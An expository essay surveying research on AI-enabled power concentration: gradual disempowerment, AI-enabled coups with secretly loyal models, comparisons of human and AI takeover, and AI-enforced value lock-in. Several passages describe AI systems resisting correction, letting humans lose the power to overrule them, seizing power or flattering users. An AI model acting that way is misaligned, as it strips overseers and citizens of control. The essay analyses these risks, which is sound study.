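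### Whether aligned AI would prevent the slow route

Tom Davidson of Forethought objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would lose their wages but not their property, which AI could invest for them. He expects power to concentrate in the hands of those who own capital, run AI companies or lead governments. He guesses that, if alignment is solved, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration among a few. This is a good objection to the most extreme version of the argument, that all humans would lose power, but it gives little reassurance to people who own nothing.

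Davidson also questions whether powerful people would let themselves be sidelined. Truthful AI could warn them, only a few dozen people would have to coordinate to resist, and a slow process would give everyone time to respond.

Competition is the main reason for doubt. Suppose two companies ask their AI systems to make them as powerful as possible within a year, but one insists that its directors approve every major decision. If approval takes a week and the AI can act in seconds, the other company will probably become more powerful, although its directors no longer decide much. Both boards might understand this and still choose speed. Davidson answers that governments can regulate companies, and that a few leading states that deal with each other repeatedly have good reason to cooperate.

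David Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, drew a historical comparison in an interview with Rob Wiblin. English kings kept their titles but became figureheads, and the landed aristocracy mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. So formal ownership and office don't guarantee real power. But the kings' losses look more like defeat by rivals than a slow process that nobody noticed. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

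Warnings would help ordinary people less than they would help leaders. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a person can see her situation accurately and act on her values while the world around her still goes against them. Many people might not even want the warnings. In the most convincing version of the slow route that Davidson can construct, companies supply AI that plays down distant risks because their customers prefer it to the truth, which would make them uncomfortable about how they live.

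AI could also act for people instead of only advising them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that aligned systems could represent citizens in public deliberation and lawmaking too complex for them to follow, which would narrow the gap between what people want and what becomes law. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Jan Kulveit agrees that this would help but points out that companies and states would have AI too. A person who sues a large company today faces other human beings and can sometimes outwit them. A cheap AI might have no chance of outwitting one that runs on far more computing power. A company's AI systems would also share one aim, while those of a million citizens would have many different aims.

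One reader proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative in a kind of giant parliament. Kulveit thinks people need a state committed to keeping them powerful. Both ideas depend on the state, which the slow route would weaken, so people would have to put them in place early.

Davidson's most radical reply is that handing decisions to AI may be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to let a wiser, well-aligned AI decide could be a grave mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a reason for caution that does not depend on competition. Just as a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stay switched on, an AI devoted only to human welfare has a reason to let people gradually lose the power to overrule it, unless its idea of welfare gives that power enough weight. The paper cites Alexis de Tocqueville's fear of a mild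 and attentive government that would keep its citizens in "perpetual childhood".

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment tend to assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. But mass unemployment could interrupt that progress by leading to strikes, sabotage or a government decision to halt the technology. An interruption could preserve people's influence if it happened while they still had leverage, though a crisis is also a common excuse for seizing power.

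### How a small group could seize power

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that if AGI is strong enough to dominate humanity and faithfully pursues human goals, whoever controls it could have more power than any existing technology gives. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people might use that power to stage a coup. Coups have always needed many willing helpers, as Kapp found, and AI could replace them.

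A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally, and then ignore an election without anyone refusing his orders. An executive at an AI company could secretly train loyalty into systems that later run an army or a ministry. That loyalty might spread, because the systems would help build their successors.

A group could also keep the strongest AI to itself. If a company's AI sped up its own improvement, the company might for some months have the equivalent of millions of outstanding strategists, hackers and weapons designers while no one else had anything comparable. Coups are rare in rich democracies partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to take part, so these countries could lose more protection than most if AI could do those people's work.

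People attempting a coup would still need an automated force or people willing to obey them, since software alone cannot hold a capital city. Rival companies might also have systems nearly as good as theirs. But gradual automation could remove these obstacles, since plotters would need far fewer people to help them overthrow a state that had already automated its army and civil service. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that gradual changes, as well as deliberate coups, could let a small elite control the world's main political and economic decisions.

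### Rule by a few people or by misaligned AI

Better alignment makes AI less likely to seize power for itself, but it also makes AI more useful to people who want to seize power. Suppose it lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 10 to 4 per cent and raises the chance of a human one from 3 to 8 per cent. If the two are equally bad, alignment helps slightly, because the total falls from 13 to 12 per cent. If a human takeover is more than 1.2 times as bad, alignment does more harm than good. These figures are invented, but they show that the value of alignment depends partly on how bad a human takeover would be compared with an AI one.

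*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) leans towards the view that human rule would be worse than AI rule. Developers reward AI models for being kind, patient and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. A human ruler might also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI. An AI able to take over the world would probably make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

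An AI that seizes power is not a typical AI, so even if AI systems have better values than people on average, those that seize power could have worse values than the people who do. Suppose people's values score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, while AI systems' values average 60, with a standard deviation of 25. If scores follow a bell curve and only those scoring below 40 seize power, the people who seize it average about 35 and the AI systems about 26.

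Davidson thinks this effect is weaker than it looks. If an AI seized power, its training to accept human control would have failed, but its other values might still be fairly good. The people most willing to seize power are likely to be unusually narcissistic or ruthless. But he also notes that a secure ruler has less reason to hurt anyone, and that most people value ordinary things such as love and friendship. He worries, too, that developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward productivity, which could produce systems that fill the future with activity of no value to anyone.

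A commenter in the forum thread *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people who had considered the question earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that human rule would probably be better in expectation. A human ruler would probably want future generations to exist, while a misaligned AI might not. But a cruel ruler could make their lives worse than not existing, and AI might let him stay in power indefinitely.

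Davidson's case relies heavily on the good behaviour of today's chatbots, which is weak evidence of how a system would behave after overthrowing every government. The two dangers also overlap. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to give it control of weapons and push aside the people who could restrain it, which would give a misaligned system an excellent opportunity to take over.

### Safeguards and their gaps

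The most direct protection against a coup is AI that obeys the law instead of the person in charge. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed this idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). A law-following military AI would refuse an order to arrest the opposition, as a good officer would. Anthropic's rule that Claude must not help anyone seize illegitimate power has a similar purpose.

But a leader can use the law to take power. In March 1933 the German parliament voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without its consent, after police had arrested many Communist members or driven them into hiding. A law-following AI would have had to decide whether that vote was valid, and either answer would have made it a political force. Such an AI also wouldn't stop a gradual takeover, since every step can be legal.

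Outside auditors could check whom an AI serves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that tests them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that makes sure the company fixes problems. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies will hire their auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

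The accord is one page long and voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called the approach "self-policing". The accord creates no common auditor and sets no testing method. Its stated priorities include cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An auditor could look for secret loyalties when checking a model's alignment, but a company could pass without such a test. The accord also applies only to companies, not to the governments that buy their systems, although heads of government are among those best placed to misuse AI.

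Sharing access to advanced AI would make it harder for one group to gain an overwhelming advantage. Hadshar favours giving several branches of government the best systems, so that a parliament or court could examine what the executive was doing. Buying from several companies would make it less likely that AI across the whole state is secretly loyal to the same person or group. But wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse dangerous abilities. Even if a parliament's AI might prove that a coup was under way, the parliament would still need someone to stop it. Sharing AI among branches of government also divides power among officials without giving any back to citizens.

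Kulveit and colleagues propose guarding against the slow route by measuring how much influence people still have, keeping human oversight of important decisions, taxing income from AI and giving people AI delegates. A country that did this alone might fall behind less careful rivals. *Position* urges governments to pass the tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens, but a government that lived on such a tax would itself resemble an oil state. Economists have suggested that oil states pay their revenue directly to citizens and then tax some of it back, so that they still have to ask citizens for money. Doing the same with AI revenue could restore some of citizens' leverage, as long as the government could not cut the payments, as Alaska's governor did.

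## How a set of values could become permanent

Past rulers who took power from their people usually lost it because they died, fell out with their allies, lost a war or faced a revolt. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but one, and the old religion gradually returned after his death. Later generations could therefore undo much of what earlier ones had imposed, but value lock-in would prevent them from doing so.

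*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that AI could make a set of values permanent. They argue that AGI would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. To do this, people would have to store the values without loss, keep AI systems acting on them, and stop anyone from interfering. They focus on whether this would be feasible and say much less about whether anyone would do it.

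### Storing values without loss

An AGI could preserve much more of its makers' judgement than a written text can. The Bible's writers didn't record enough of their views for anyone now to tell what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. But an AGI's makers could spend years discussing borderline cases with it and then store a copy. Centuries later, officials could start up that copy, describe a new dilemma and ask for a ruling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

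A stored copy of the values need not decay. A computer can keep several copies of the same data and correct any that differ from the majority, so each extra copy makes an uncorrected error much less likely. It can also protect calculations by running each step several times and using the most common result. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the total number of steps. Making a billion-step calculation a million times longer would require only about two-thirds more hardware per step.

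This works only if errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy on it at once, so an institution would also have to keep copies in many places. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase its values.

### Keeping AI loyal to the stored values

An AI with perfectly stored values could still stop acting on them. It has to keep learning about a changing world, and if its goals are hard to separate from its beliefs and habits, as people's seem to be, learning could change those goals. Error correction would not prevent this, because the change would not come from a hardware fault.

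Finnveden and his co-authors suggest several precautions. An AI doing routine work could frequently return to a well-tested state. An AI that needed years of experience, such as a researcher, could work under copies that had learned less, and these copies would have to approve each new design. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders and let them compare their conclusions.

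It could also let them vote. If five judges are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 0.9 per cent of the time. With 11 judges the figure falls to 0.03 per cent, and with 21 to about one in 740,000.

Voting is much less effective against errors that the judges share. Suppose each judge is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but in 2 per cent of cases a common flaw misleads all of them. Five judges then reach the wrong verdict about 2.5 per cent of the time, and even a million judges would be wrong at least 2 per cent of the time. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share flaws, and they may also influence one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tested groups of identical language models in which earlier recommendations fed into later decisions, and found that small early leads could snowball.

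Longer reasoning may not remove a shared bias either. *Martingale Score* (2025) examines "belief entrenchment", a systematic tendency to become surer of what one already believes, whatever the evidence. A sound reasoner who is 70 per cent sure should not expect to become surer after more thought, because any reason to expect that would be a reason to be surer now. If copies of an AI start at 70 per cent and reliably finish at 80, they are gaining confidence without evidence, and a vote among them would hide the problem.

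Testing could also fail to catch an AI that behaves well until it sees an input its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution could supervise the AI whenever such an input appeared, or inspect its reasoning directly if the tools were good enough.

A very cautious institution could preserve its values by avoiding anything that might unsettle them. If an argument made its AI systems disagree or doubt their values, it could keep them from hearing that argument again. It could stop all philosophical inquiry, and even halt technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose. Even an incoherent set of values could survive this way, because the institution would prevent anyone from examining it. This strengthens the case that values could be made permanent, but it also makes that prospect much worse, since the values most in need of correction might be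 the ones their holders protected most.

People who wanted lock-in would also face an easier alignment problem than today's developers do. AI of roughly human ability could be enough, and it could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban its competitors. The AI would not need to share the values of the institution's founders exactly, because a founder might prefer an AI that mostly agreed with him to a long line of human heirs who each agreed a little less than the one before.

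### Stopping interference

The last step assumes that an institution already has unchallenged military and economic power. If loyal AI did all its essential work, people could bring the institution down only by attacking it, and it could watch them closely enough to prevent an attack.

The cost would not be prohibitive. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, so running one AI to watch each person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 per person a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall to about $2,400 after 20 years, and AGI would probably have made the world much richer by then.

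Much less surveillance might be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once, and from leaving to found a rival civilisation in space. It might let them say what they liked, because their opinions could not threaten it, and could even let them vote on many questions. People under such an institution might feel quite free, though they could never replace it.

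### How low the risk must be

Assuming the risk of change is the same every year, a set of values needs an annual risk below about 7 in 10 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

| Time to survive, with an even chance | Highest annual risk |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 145 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 1.4 billion |

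Natural disasters alone make it unlikely that humanity as it is now would last a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Toby Ord's estimate that asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilisation for good this century. That is about one in a million a year, which would leave a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. An AI civilisation could be more likely to survive. The greatest danger from a large asteroid or volcano is dust that blocks sunlight for years and kills crops, but AIs don't need crops, and their computers could run on nuclear power.

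Nobody could confirm such a low risk by experience, because a century without change would be almost as likely with an annual risk of one in 1,000 as with one in a million. But people can take permanence seriously without being confident that the risk would be low. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that an institution's annual risk of change is 1 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it is one in 100 million. The average risk is 0.8 per cent a year, and an institution that faced that risk every year would almost certainly change within a thousand years. Yet the chance of lasting a million years unchanged is nearly 20 per cent, because the institution would almost certainly survive if the lower figure were correct.

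### Other ways for values to last

MacAskill adds several ways values could last even without a single institution built to preserve them. The most obvious is immortality, because leaders who never aged, or who ran as software, could hold power indefinitely. He imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Copies of a person might be less united than this suggests, because each could want power or comfort for itself. Ending ageing might also make less difference than people expect. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, mentioned in *AGI and Lock-in*, found that the average dictator would stay in office only about four years longer if ageing ended. Most dictators lose power for other reasons, so immortality would matter mainly if loyal AI also removed those reasons.

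People could also design their successors. Most future minds may be artificial, and their makers could choose what those minds want. A dictator would not need secret police if every citizen had been created devoted to him. A free society could also make its values permanent by accident. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. If moral progress works this way, a generation that gave all its successors its own moral views would stop that progress, even though every parent might mean well.

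With enough knowledge of minds, adults could change themselves too. A religious zealot might make his faith immune to any evidence, and a political activist might make her loyalty to a party permanent. Social pressure could spread the practice if people had to prove their decency by giving themselves an unshakeable horror of whatever their community condemned.

Values might become permanent even if no one dominated the world. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, many groups could keep what they had. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found new weapons. At technological maturity, when people have made every major invention, there would be no new weapons to find, so a defensive advantage could last.

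Space could make the starting positions especially important. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies. Each craft could carry an AGI and machines to build an industrial base. If star systems were easy to defend, their first owners could keep them for as long as they liked. Allocating star systems first come, first served would favour whoever was strongest when the ships left. An auction would favour whoever was richest, so a family that owned 1 per cent of the world's wealth at the time might end up with 1 per cent of the stars for billions of years. A fairer method could also go wrong, and it might be impossible to revise afterwards.

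This argument depends on star systems staying easy to defend, which nobody can check today. If they do, an unfair division of them could last without surveillance or ideology, simply because the owners never sell.

### From ten years to a million

A ruler would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can at first secure its power for only 10 years. It uses that time to find a way to stay in power for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls the point where this process can sustain itself "lock-in escape velocity".

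Because each term is twice as long as the last, 17 terms add up to about 1.3 million years. If the government had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each term, it would have a 42 per cent chance of surviving all 17. With a 90 per cent chance per term, that falls to 17 per cent. So an institution could become nearly permanent even if no term was much safer than the one before, as long as the terms kept getting longer. The doubling is the weak point, because a government that can plan safely for 40 years has not shown that it can plan for 40,000.

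Leaders might start making their values permanent for ordinary reasons. AGI could bring so many inventions and shifts of power within a few years that they would need a far more stable society just to be safe for the rest of their lives. Once they had paid for surveillance and reliable AI, making the arrangement last ten times longer might cost little more. They could also decide what to preserve as they went along, so there might never be a clear moment when lock-in happened.

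Well-meaning people would face the temptation too. A democrat might think it reckless to leave any chance of a fascist government returning. Two rival countries might prefer a treaty that AI enforced forever to the risk of war. Yet MacAskill warned, in a conversation with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, that trying to make today's best guesses permanent could lock in errors that nobody can yet see.

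### How confident the proponents are

Finnveden and his co-authors consider the arguments about storing values and preventing interference solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal. Although they know of no credible objection to complete stability, they can't identify every possible cause of drift, let alone rule each one out.

They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that stability could last a trillion years, and they give it at least a 20 per cent chance. Aliens are the main exception because they might be stronger than any institution from Earth, though a meeting is probably billions of years away. Usable energy will also run out eventually, and physics may turn out to differ from what we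 expect.

These judgements are about what people could do after someone had built AGI and solved alignment, not whether they would do it. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that even a small chance adds up. A society with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a state it would never leave would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 years and a 99 per cent chance within 5,000. But the paper also accepts that almost nobody might want an institution that they could not change after changing their minds, and that rivals might fail to agree on one. And if careful reflection always led to similar values, only people who refused to reflect could lock in very different ones.

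MacAskill goes further and estimates that the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes spread, will shrink by about a third this century. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds. Shrinking the variance by a third would be like learning enough to move the odds to 79 to 21. Much would be settled, but the worse outcome would still be quite possible.

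MacAskill attributes most of this reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He disagrees with the common view that only extinction has permanent effects and that everything else will fade over time. He argues that even extinction might not leave this part of the universe empty, since another species could evolve high intelligence or aliens could arrive. Preventing extinction would then mostly change who lives here, which has the same kind of lasting effect as changing who holds power. This is a good reason not to treat extinction as unique, but it does not support any particular figure, and the estimate of a third is a personal judgement.

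### Constitutions and customs

The history of written constitutions gives a much lower starting estimate for permanence. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) counted 792 new constitutional systems in independent states since 1789. By the time of their study, countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, leaving 192 in force. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, concludes that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that just 14 of about 900 national constitutions had ever lasted 100 years.

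An even chance of lasting 19 years corresponds to a risk of ending of about 3.6 per cent each year. For an institution to have an even chance of lasting a million years, that annual risk would need to be about 50,000 times lower.

Constitutions are an imperfect measure of how long values or power last, and counting them can make a country look less or more stable than it was. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions between 1844 and the 2007 study, but by the researchers' account its government remained authoritarian throughout. In Chile, the constitution that Pinochet commissioned in 1980 outlived his dictatorship, though with large amendments.

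Elkins and colleagues trace most constitutional failures to executives who want more power than the rules allow, often during a war or another crisis. Constitutions last longer when other institutions enforce them and when people can amend them easily. Loyal AI could strengthen enforcement and prevent many crises, so past failure rates may be a poor guide to how long future constitutions will last. But constitutions have often survived because people could change what they said, so a lasting constitution does not necessarily preserve a fixed set of values.

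Customs can outlast constitutions, and according to one theory, they would last even longer in a calmer world. When conditions barely change, what worked for grandparents still works for their grandchildren, so people have good reason to follow tradition. In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Giuliano and Nunn (2020) tested this with records of how much the climate had varied between 20-year generations. They found that people whose ancestors lived in a more variable climate now place less importance on tradition. If this is right, a world where AI had prevented most upheavals might become more conservative without anyone enforcing it.

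The evidence has since weakened. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, found several major inconsistencies between the study's description of its methods and its computer code. A published correction dealt with some of them. When Bertoli and colleagues made the code match the text, the relationship between climate and tradition became less clear.

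Scholars also dispute whether history is moving towards rigidity. MacAskill has compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls this pattern of early malleability and later rigidity contentious, along with his claims that society is unusually malleable now and that people today can shape its future values. A few cases support him, such as the long life of the US Constitution and the world religions. But people forget most of the values that didn't last, which makes the pattern easy to overstate.

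### Whether competition would keep changing values

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) argues that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, but their values often change greatly. Software does not age, yet it "rots" as the systems around it change and programmers patch it. Hanson thinks that permanent values would require one power to take over the world and stay the same forever, and he doubts that a single AI could suddenly become strong enough to do this.

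Finnveden and his co-authors partly answer this, since frequent resets and a halt to new technology would remove much of what makes software degrade. But a society could safely stop changing only if it had no serious rivals. If it had rivals, it could preserve its values through caution and still lose most of its influence. Suppose one group of AI systems carefully checks that every successor shares its values, and this lowers its growth from 10 to 9 per cent a year. A less careful group that started at the same size would be about 2.5 times as large after a century and six times as large after two.

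Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result of such pressures an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Competition between digital minds might similarly favour minds that cared only about work. Bostrom imagined an extreme case in which these minds might even stop being conscious, if consciousness gave them no economic advantage.

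Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between states, or a strong advantage for defenders. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of them, its probability is at least the chance that all three are absent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance that cooperation then fails too, and a 70 per cent chance that defenders then have no strong advantage. The chance that all three are absent is the product, 21 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that dismissing competition requires being very confident about at least one of the three.

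The same three conditions would also make it easier to lock in chosen values. By escaping competition, a world could keep values it might otherwise lose, but it would also create the power to freeze its values. Hanson considers that power the greater danger. He thinks a central authority strong enough to limit competition would make values converge much faster than competition would, even if it aimed to give people time to reflect.

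Competition could also make a set of values permanent. Once people had made every major invention, the most competitive way of life might stay dominant indefinitely because no new invention would disrupt it. Nobody would have chosen its values, but later generations would find them just as hard to escape.

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge describes "AI polytheism", a world of perhaps trillions of AI systems in balance with one another, as an alternative to rule by one AI. How harsh such a world would be depends on who selects the AI systems. *The Selfish Machine* points out that people choose which systems to copy, and may choose docile and obedient ones, as farmers did with animals. In that case, even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AI. The paper agrees that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. So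 competition would erode human values much more once AI systems had begun to choose their own successors than while people remained the buyers.

### Feedback between people and models

A weaker kind of entrenchment may already be happening. Language models learn from what people write, and people then learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could make a whole population confident in the same false beliefs.

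In their mathematical model, people each gather evidence about some quantity and report their opinion to an AI. The AI combines the opinions and sends back a summary, which each person treats as independent evidence. But the summary includes that person's opinion, so everyone counts some evidence twice. They report back with more confidence, and the AI passes that confidence on.

The outcome depends on the product of the number of people, how much the AI trusts each person, and how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means giving another's opinion as much credit as one's own. If the product is below 1, everyone eventually finds the truth, but if it is above 1, the group almost surely does not. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough to push the product above 1. In simulations with a product of 0.9, opinions approached the truth, while at 1.1 every run settled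 on a false answer.

The model leaves out much that could break the loop. People check facts, and they may trust a summary less when it draws on millions of strangers. AI can also learn from sources other than human opinion, such as experiments or mathematical proofs, though these seldom settle moral questions.

Qiu and colleagues then had 100 copies of a small language model play people with opinions on four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions. Over repeated rounds, the group's opinions always converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but it is weak evidence about people, because the agents were told to trust the authority, received no new evidence and all shared one model's tendencies.

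The researchers also analysed a year of real conversations, 837,989 in total, between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend also turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could examine. When they followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

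An update could coincide with other changes, such as a shift in what people used the service for. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred, and they call for randomised trials, which AI companies could run most easily. For now, the records suggest that opinion may be narrowing in some settings, but they do not show that anyone has become unable to change their mind.

Research from 2026 adds possible mechanisms. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models people who use AI to write to one another. In the model, the effect of a small fixed bias in the AI grows as messages go back and forth, even if the AI never learns anything new. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI help can change the conclusions scientists draw. It also cites earlier work in which scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, while science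 as a whole covered fewer topics. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) warns that AI which speeds up work within existing theories makes them harder to abandon. But AI has also overturned mathematical conjectures that many experts believed, which gives some reason to doubt this.

Giving everyone a personal AI may keep people from becoming more alike but make it harder for each person to change. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes how a shared assistant can make each person's writing clearer while making everyone's style more alike, and how personalisation can preserve the differences under some conditions. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap". An assistant that closely matches a user's past preferences earns her trust, so she relies on it more, and it then holds her to the views she had when it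 learned them. Flattery makes this worse by hiding the signs that her views and the assistant's have drifted apart. Alignment with preferences could therefore stop a person from growing even when it works much as its designers intended.

Mixed groups of people and AI may do better than groups of AI alone. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* cites an experiment in which chains of AI systems rewriting stories lost variety, while chains that included people kept a better balance of creativity and diversity. Another experiment found preliminary signs that opinions became less polarised in mixed networks.

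Companies also replace their models often, so a narrowing that one model causes need not last. The narrowing would be harder to reverse if each new model learned from people whom earlier models had already made more alike. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet studied this full loop and that its long-run effects on human behaviour are unknown.

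## How values could be kept open to change

Whether one generation may bind the next is a much older question than AI. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it but not deplete it, and that the dead have no rights over it. He concluded that every law should expire once half of the adults alive when it was made have died. From a French mortality table, he calculated that this would take 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Half of all national constitutions have lasted 19 years or less.

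Jefferson worried most about debt. He imagined a generation that borrows from bankers in Genoa, spends the money and pays no interest for 19 years. Its successors must then pay 12⅝ per cent of the original loan every year forever, because 19 years of unpaid interest at 5 per cent has been added to the debt. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, finds that much of the letter was commonplace at the time, although Jefferson believed nobody had raised the question before.

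Jefferson argued that each generation's power to repeal laws it dislikes is worth much less than an expiry date on those laws. The people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery corrupt the assemblies that act for them, so a bad law can survive long after most people have turned against it.

Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the idea was a great one but mostly unworkable. A government that had to win renewal every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, and if renewal failed, the country might have no government at all. Property rights would lapse along with the laws behind them. He also argued that the dead leave benefits as well as burdens, since they improve the land and may borrow to repel an invasion that would have harmed their descendants. Madison thought that people give tacit assent to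 existing laws by not objecting to them. If silence could not count as assent, no law would bind anyone who came of age until they had personally agreed to it.

### A constitution that enforces itself

Jefferson's argument is stronger if an AI enforces the constitution and most of the people it will govern are not yet born. The AI would then be another obstacle to repeal. Tacit assent would also mean less, because people's silence is weak evidence that they agree if they could not have objected successfully or if their makers designed them to approve. But Madison was right that some obligations benefit those who inherit them. Most people born in 2150, for example, would probably be glad to be bound by a permanent ban on engineered plagues.

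Jefferson's formula would stop protecting later generations if people lived much longer. His 19-year limit on laws implies that about 3.6 per cent of adults die each year. If medicine cut that to 0.1 per cent, half of the lawmakers would still be alive after nearly 700 years, and their laws would bind everyone born in the meantime.

Such a constitution could have prolonged American slavery. Suppose the US government had built a powerful AI in 1800 and aligned it with the prevailing view of slavery among people in power. The country then held almost 900,000 people in slavery, about one in six of its population. The AI would have caught those who escaped and exposed every planned revolt. If a new kind of case had arisen in 1850, it would have consulted a stored copy of itself from 1800. American slavery ended in 1865 after decades of escapes, petitions and argument, a civil war and a constitutional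 amendment. An AI that controlled the army and the police could have prevented most of these.

### What has to stay fixed

Keeping values open to change requires making something else stable, such as a ban on seizing power. If nothing were permanent, the first group to gain enough power could decide the future for everyone else. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon, who had seized power in a coup, restored it in 1802. West Germany's 1949 constitution tries to provide this stability by forbidding any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity or its democratic basis.

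AI could make such a rule much firmer. It could guard a procedure for changing values instead of a particular set of values. It could resist any change made by force, fraud or secret reprogramming, and accept any change that people endorsed by voting or after a period of reflection. The methods that could preserve a tyrant's values for millions of years, such as stored copies that check one another, could preserve this procedure equally well.

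The difficulty is deciding whose endorsement counts. In a hypothetical state in 1800, 60 adults are free and 40 are enslaved. Of the free adults, 45 want to keep slavery and 15 want to end it, so slavery survives if only they vote. If the enslaved adults also vote, all of them to end it, abolition wins by 55 to 45. An AI that faithfully upheld the free adults' vote would preserve slavery and could truthfully report that the voters had endorsed it.

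The outcome also depends on the default. Suppose all 100 people in a society vote, but any change needs a two-thirds majority. If 55 vote for abolition, it fails. If slavery instead expired unless two-thirds voted to renew it, only 45 would vote for renewal and slavery would end. This supports Jefferson's preference for expiry over repeal. But a law against slavery that needed the same majority for renewal would lapse even if 60 people supported it, which is the kind of danger that worried Madison.

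### Designs compared

Proposals for keeping values open differ in what they hold fixed and in who can change the rest.

| Design | What it fixes | Who can make changes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigible AI | The AI's acceptance of correction | Whoever controls it | It serves bad controllers |
| AI with its own good values | The values, or a way of improving them | Mainly the AI | It resists correction when it is wrong |
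| A mixture of the two | Some refusals, plus acceptance of shutdown | Controllers, within limits | Controllers train the refusals away |
| Expiry dates | A date for renewal | Whoever holds power on that date | Protections lapse, or renewal becomes routine |
| Long reflection | Safety, and a delay on irreversible choices | People who take part in the debate | Existing wrongs continue |
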